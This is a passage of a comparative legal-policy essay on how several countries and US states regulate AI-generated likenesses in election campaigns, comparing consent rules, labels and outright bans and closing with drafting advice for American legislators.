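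That draft was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, but no law had been passed by then. Zenia Stampe, the culture minister, introduced a bill on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). No report of its passage had appeared by early December, so the right played no part in any 2026 election. Cyprus adopted a similar right in March 2026, using the AI Act's definition of a deepfake, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

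Although the Danish draft looks like a pure consent rule, in practice it is close to the French rule, under which a label can take the place of consent. An imitation counts as realistic only if people are likely to confuse it with the real person, and according to the draft's explanatory notes, an imitation clearly marked as digital will not ordinarily cause that confusion. A rival could therefore probably publish clip B with a large notice on it.

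Satire is the hardest part of the Danish rule to apply. The draft exempts caricature, parody and criticism of power unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The October bill keeps the exemption and its limit, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe told reporters that someone had turned a photo from her own profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She found it deeply intrusive, even if it ended with the word "satire". She would let the courts draw the line between satire and abuse, which she admits will be difficult.

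Platforms would make most decisions, however. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes the draft as a legal basis for using the Digital Services Act's procedures against unauthorised imitations. Those procedures suit a politician like Karsten Hønge, whose likeness people have misused in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland, because nobody can sue over each post. They suit a campaign with a valid licence less well, because a moderator who receives a complaint a week before polling day won't have the signed release. The draft also lets people agree to transfer their consent and the right to reuse an imitation, so a candidate could sign away control of later versions.

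An American court would probably first consider how the law treats satire. Calvert recalls that in 1988 the Supreme Court protected a magazine's fake advertisement portraying the preacher Jerry Falwell as a drunk and a hypocrite, even though Falwell had not consented to it. A law that punished realistic imitation solely because the subject had not consented would need a broad exemption for criticism, which the Danish draft has and Minnesota's statute lacks.

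### Consent or a label, either of which is enough

Article 226-8 of the French penal code punishes anyone who shares AI-generated pictures or sound of a person with the public, or even with one other person, without the subject's consent, unless the artificial origin is obvious or the publisher expressly mentions it. A 2024 law on digital services added this provision to an older rule on montages, which covers editing by any technique. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of €15,000, or two years and €45,000 if the publication is online.

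The French offence requires no harm, no election and no intent to influence votes. It therefore covers a flattering clone that a volunteer published without asking, as well as clip B. A publisher can easily comply by adding a notice. The text doesn't specify the notice's size, wording or timing, so a late and vague label like the one on Ken Paxton's ad about James Talarico might be enough.

Article 226-8 does not protect viewers of clip A, in which a candidate's clone speaks Spanish, because the candidate agreed to it. During France's municipal elections in March 2026, a candidate could have published such a clip unlabelled without breaching either this article or the AI Act, whose labelling duty began only in August. Consent under the French article now removes the need for a label mainly for private users and for montages made without AI.

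As a model for the United States, the French rule has two advantages over Minnesota's. It punishes only material that may deceive, and it lets critics speak if they add a short label. A court would still have to decide whether requiring that label is compelled speech.

### The same label for everyone

Public Citizen's model state law applies whether or not the subject consented. In the 90 days before an election, it covers anyone who distributes a fake that they know, or should know, is deceptive. The required notice reads "This video has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", with "image" or "audio" replacing "video" where appropriate. The text must be easy for an average viewer to read and must stay on screen throughout a video. Satire is exempt. The penalty for a first violation would normally be no more than $1,000.

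Two of its provisions weaken it against approved clones. The duty depends on the publisher's intent to injure or deceive, which lets a campaign decide that its own clip needs no label. Only the depicted candidate may ask a court for an injunction, and a candidate who approved the clip won't. The rival can't sue, so only the state's election agency can act. The "should have known" standard is also risky under the First Amendment, because it would penalise careless speakers as well as liars.

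India's rules make technology companies responsible for most disclosure. Amendments to its information technology rules took effect on 20 February 2026, before that spring's state elections. They cover realistic audio and video, made or altered with AI or other software, that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Companies that offer tools for making such media must label it and embed metadata, and large social media platforms must require users to declare it. These duties apply even if the person depicted consented. The rules exclude good-faith editing, translation and accessibility work that leaves the substance intact.

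In a separate instruction in October 2025, the Election Commission of India told parties to label synthetic campaign material across at least 10% of the visible area, or for the first 10% of an audio recording. Parties must keep records of who made the material and remove misleading fakes from their own accounts within three hours of learning of them. The instruction also bars material that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice without their consent in a way likely to deceive voters. In India, consent therefore matters only to this ban, which applies even to labelled material.

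Under these rules, the party would have had to label the Manoj Tiwari videos even if he had approved every word. It would have needed to embed the label, since the videos spread through WhatsApp groups. In the United States, a rule that the label cover 10% of the screen would face the objection that defeated California's and Hawaii's larger labels, although it would be a much lighter burden.

### A separate rule for self-portrayal

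Under California's AB 502, candidates who portray themselves must still use the ordinary label, so the rule is lighter for them only because their critics face a ban. A state could go further and let candidates use a milder notice on their own clones, or no notice at all, as YouTube does for people who clone their own voices.

An exception for self-portrayal suits a translation or a restored voice, but applying it requires deciding who is portraying whom. A campaign's staff usually make the video, a party may pay for it, and an outside group may publish it with permission. An exception that covers only candidates leaves out endorsements by other politicians, while one that covers anyone who has consented makes every dispute depend on the release.

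It is also the label rule most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because it would burden critics more than the politicians they mock. India's exclusions for translation and accessibility would reach the same result more safely, since they depend on how someone changed the recording and apply to every speaker.

### A ban whatever the subject agreed

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE) writes the country's detailed rules on campaign advertising. TSE's *Resolução Nº 23.732* (2024) prohibits synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person to harm or favour a candidacy, even with authorisation ("ainda que mediante autorização"). The penalty can be the loss of a candidate's registration or, after the election, of the office.

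This text bans clips A, B and C (the dead leader's endorsement), even if they are labeled. It also bans a clip of an invented nurse praising a health policy. Read literally, it would stop a candidate in Jennifer Wexton's position from campaigning in a restored voice. AI-generated still images, chatbots and avatars remain legal with a label, but a bot may not simulate a conversation with the candidate.

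The court has enforced the ban strictly. In a case about the 2024 mayoral race in Fortaleza, TSE (2026) restored a fine over a video with an altered face and voice, holding that the ban applies even without proof that the video could mislead anyone. The judges unanimously rejected candidate Evandro Leitão's appeal on 8 May 2026.

The TSE's *Resolução Nº 23.755* (2026) added a blackout for the October general election. From 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after, nobody could publish, repost or promote new synthetic media using the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. The resolution also lets a judge reverse the burden of proof when a complainant would find it too hard to show that a clip is synthetic. The publisher must then explain how and at which stages they used AI, and show that the information is true.

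In practice, the line between media that is banned outright and media that only needs a label is unclear. In June 2026 the congressman Lindbergh Farias posted a realistic AI video of a football match in which a team including him and President Lula beat one including Flávio Bolsonaro, a rival presidential hopeful. In TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação Nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the court ordered the video taken down because it had no clear AI notice. The court allowed Farias to repost it with one, which is hard to reconcile with a ban that applies even to labelled media. One judge, Floriano de Azevedo Marques, wrote separately that the ban also applied, even to a message that benefits the person shown.

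Three Brazilian electoral lawyers, Coura, de Liz and Gomes, criticised this division before the vote in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*. They argue that generative AI can now create from nothing what deepfakes once made by altering an existing video, so the rules treat similar cases inconsistently. A campaign that cannot tell which rule applies has to assume the stricter one, and the penalty could make it lose the election.

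South Korea's ban is simpler and depends on how close the election is. In the 90 days before an election, Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act bans making or spreading AI-generated sound, images or video for campaign purposes if voters would struggle to tell the material from reality. Before that period, the material needs a label. Breaking the ban can bring up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the ban began on 5 March.

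South Korea's ban on realistic synthetic media in the last three months before an election has no exception for consent. Yoon Suk-yeol's party openly used "AI Yoon", an avatar built from recordings he had made for the purpose, in his successful 2022 presidential campaign. Today the party could not use such a realistic avatar in those three months. The ban spares regulators from checking consent releases and labels when they have the least time, but it blocks honest uses as well as deceptive ones.

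An American ban on labelled, authorised media would almost certainly fail in court. Courts in California and Hawaii struck down less strict laws that allowed some labelled material, and the ban's defenders would have to explain why a label was not enough.

The table shows how each text applies to the four sample clips, assuming a campaign published them shortly before an election. The AI Act's labelling duty also applies in France, Italy and Denmark.

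| | A: own clone in Spanish | B: unlabelled attack | C: dead leader's endorsement | D: obvious parody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | No offence under Article 612-quater | Offence if it causes unjust harm | Probably no offence | No offence |
| Denmark (draft) | Lawful | Unlawful unless clearly marked | Protected for 50 years after death; a clear mark probably suffices | Lawful |
| France | No offence | Offence until labelled | Unclear for the dead | No offence |
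| Public Citizen's model | Label if meant to deceive voters | Label | Probably not covered | Exempt |
| India | Label | Label, and barred if likely to deceive | Label | Probably no label |
| Brazil | Banned | Banned | Banned | Possibly banned because of the cloned voice |
| South Korea | Banned for 90 days | Banned for 90 days | Banned for 90 days | Lawful if easily told from reality |

### Whether a consent element helps in an American court

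An American drafter might write consent into a disclosure law hoping that judges will treat it as a ban on impersonation, which states may punish. The comparison is fair up to a point, because impostors claim an identity or authority they don't have, and permission is therefore a complete defence. Proving that a candidate never authorised a cloned speech is much like proving that a man in a police uniform was never an officer.

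Consent fits less well into fraud law, where the victim is the person deceived. A candidate's consent to fabricated footage of a flood rescue would be no defence if the campaign used it to trick donors. A Maryland bill of 2025 treated deceptive synthetic media as a form of election fraud. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, called this a thoughtful way to narrow a ban in its *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), but doubted that it would survive strict scrutiny. A drafter therefore has to choose between an impersonation law, which needs a consent element, and a fraud law, which is better without one.

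Impersonation also requires deception, which a lack of consent doesn't prove. A comedian who mimics a senator without permission deceives nobody if the audience knows who is performing. A state would also have to answer the objection that its law gives politicians a veto over their critics. It could reply that the law covers unauthorised flattery too, but few politicians will complain about being flattered.

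Consent probably helps a law only as an extra condition that narrows it. If a prosecutor must prove that a clip was unauthorised as well as realistic, unlabelled and likely to deceive, the offence covers less and is closer to impersonation. A law looks like protection for politicians if the legality of a labelled clip depends on the subject's consent, as in Minnesota. Even the narrow version doesn't cover clones the subject approved, so a state that wants voters to know about those needs a disclosure rule.

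### What *Citizens United* could support

*Citizens United* (2010) is the best precedent for requiring political ads to disclose whether the subject of synthetic media consented, more because of the specific notice it upheld than its general praise of disclosure. Federal law required television ads from outside groups to name who was responsible for them, in speech and in readable text shown for at least four seconds, and to state that no candidate had authorised them. Citizens United argued that losing four seconds was too heavy a burden on the 10- and 30-second ads it wanted to run. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement, partly because it avoided confusion about whether a candidate had paid for the ads.

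A corner label that stays on screen interferes less with a 10-second deepfake ad than a four-second spoken notice does. American law already makes some political advertisers disclose whether a candidate authorised their message, so a notice such as "Synthetic voice, approved by the candidate" would extend a familiar practice. It would also prevent a similar confusion, since viewers might otherwise think the candidate had recorded the speech.

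Naming a sponsor differs from casting doubt on a message, and the precedent has other limits too. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centres against notices that California had required of them, and it stressed that more lenient review is for "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the speaker's own services. A court is less likely to treat "manipulated" as neutral than "AI-generated voice", because "manipulated" hints at dishonesty while "AI-generated voice" only describes how someone made the ad. The Supreme Court has never decided whether an AI label counts as campaign disclosure.

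A label has the best chance of surviving in court if it applies to paid advertisements, falls on the advertiser and uses the same words for everyone. A 2025 Illinois bill applied to paid advertisements, according to R Street Institute. The duty should fall on advertisers because courts have been wary of placing it on others. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld an order against a Maryland law that made news sites publish details of the political ads they carried. Montana's loss to a political committee shows that even a rule on campaign groups can fail, but Montana's rule depended on intent to injure or deceive, and a uniform label would not.

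### A drafter's order of choices

The trigger for disclosure should come first, because a bad one undermines the rest of the law. The safest trigger for an American state is a paid political ad containing a realistic image, video or recording of a person saying or doing something the advertiser knows they did not say or do. It should apply whether the depiction helps or hurts a candidate. R Street Institute objects that deepfake laws make officials decide what is true in politics. This trigger mostly avoids that problem, since an official has to decide only whether a recorded event took place. But it misses unpaid posts, which are much of what supporters share. A European legislature has more freedom to regulate those posts and can start from the AI Act's wider duty.

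Consent should not decide whether the audience gets a label. A drafter who also wants to protect the depicted person can add a separate legal claim, modelled on French law, for unlabelled realistic media that the person did not authorise. The text should require consent to publishing the specific version, since rules that refer only to creation leave the status of leaked drafts unclear. The publisher should have to produce the release, because a candidate cannot easily prove that none exists. Brazil's reversal of the burden of proof goes too far for the United States, because it can make speakers prove that their message is true.

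The label should be a short phrase that names the technique, such as "AI-generated voice", "Translated by AI" or "Simulated event". It should avoid Public Citizen's word "manipulated", which is accusatory. The law should set the label's minimum size as a modest share of the picture, never in relation to the largest text on screen. The label should appear throughout a video and at the beginning of an audio recording. Under India's 10% rule, it would take up three seconds of a 30-second radio spot, less than the four seconds the U.S. Supreme Court accepted for sponsor disclosures.

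How long before an election the law should apply depends on the remedy. A label on paid ads does little harm far from an election, so Michigan's rule applies all year. A cautious drafter could instead copy the notice requirement in *Citizens United*, which covered broadcasts in the 60 days before a general election. The power to stop publication needs a much shorter window, perhaps 30 days, because it is justified by the lack of time to answer. That window should open when voting starts, if that is earlier. Brazil's 72-hour blackout is short enough to fit this justification, but it also bans honest, labelled clips.

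Satire should be exempt from labelling when a reasonable viewer would recognise it as satire. A limit like Denmark's, for satire that misinforms, would leave satirists guessing how a court will see the joke. It is better instead to hold anyone who removes a parody's title and republishes it as real responsible for that version. Some viewers will still be fooled, and US law probably has to accept this.

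The last choice is who may sue, which determines whether the rule is ever enforced against media made with consent. The depicted person should be able to sue over unauthorised use. For a missing label, an election agency and any candidate in the same race should be able to act, because the person depicted in an approved clone has no reason to. Letting every viewer sue, as California once did, encourages people to harass ordinary speakers with lawsuits. The usual remedy should be adding the label, as in the Farias case.
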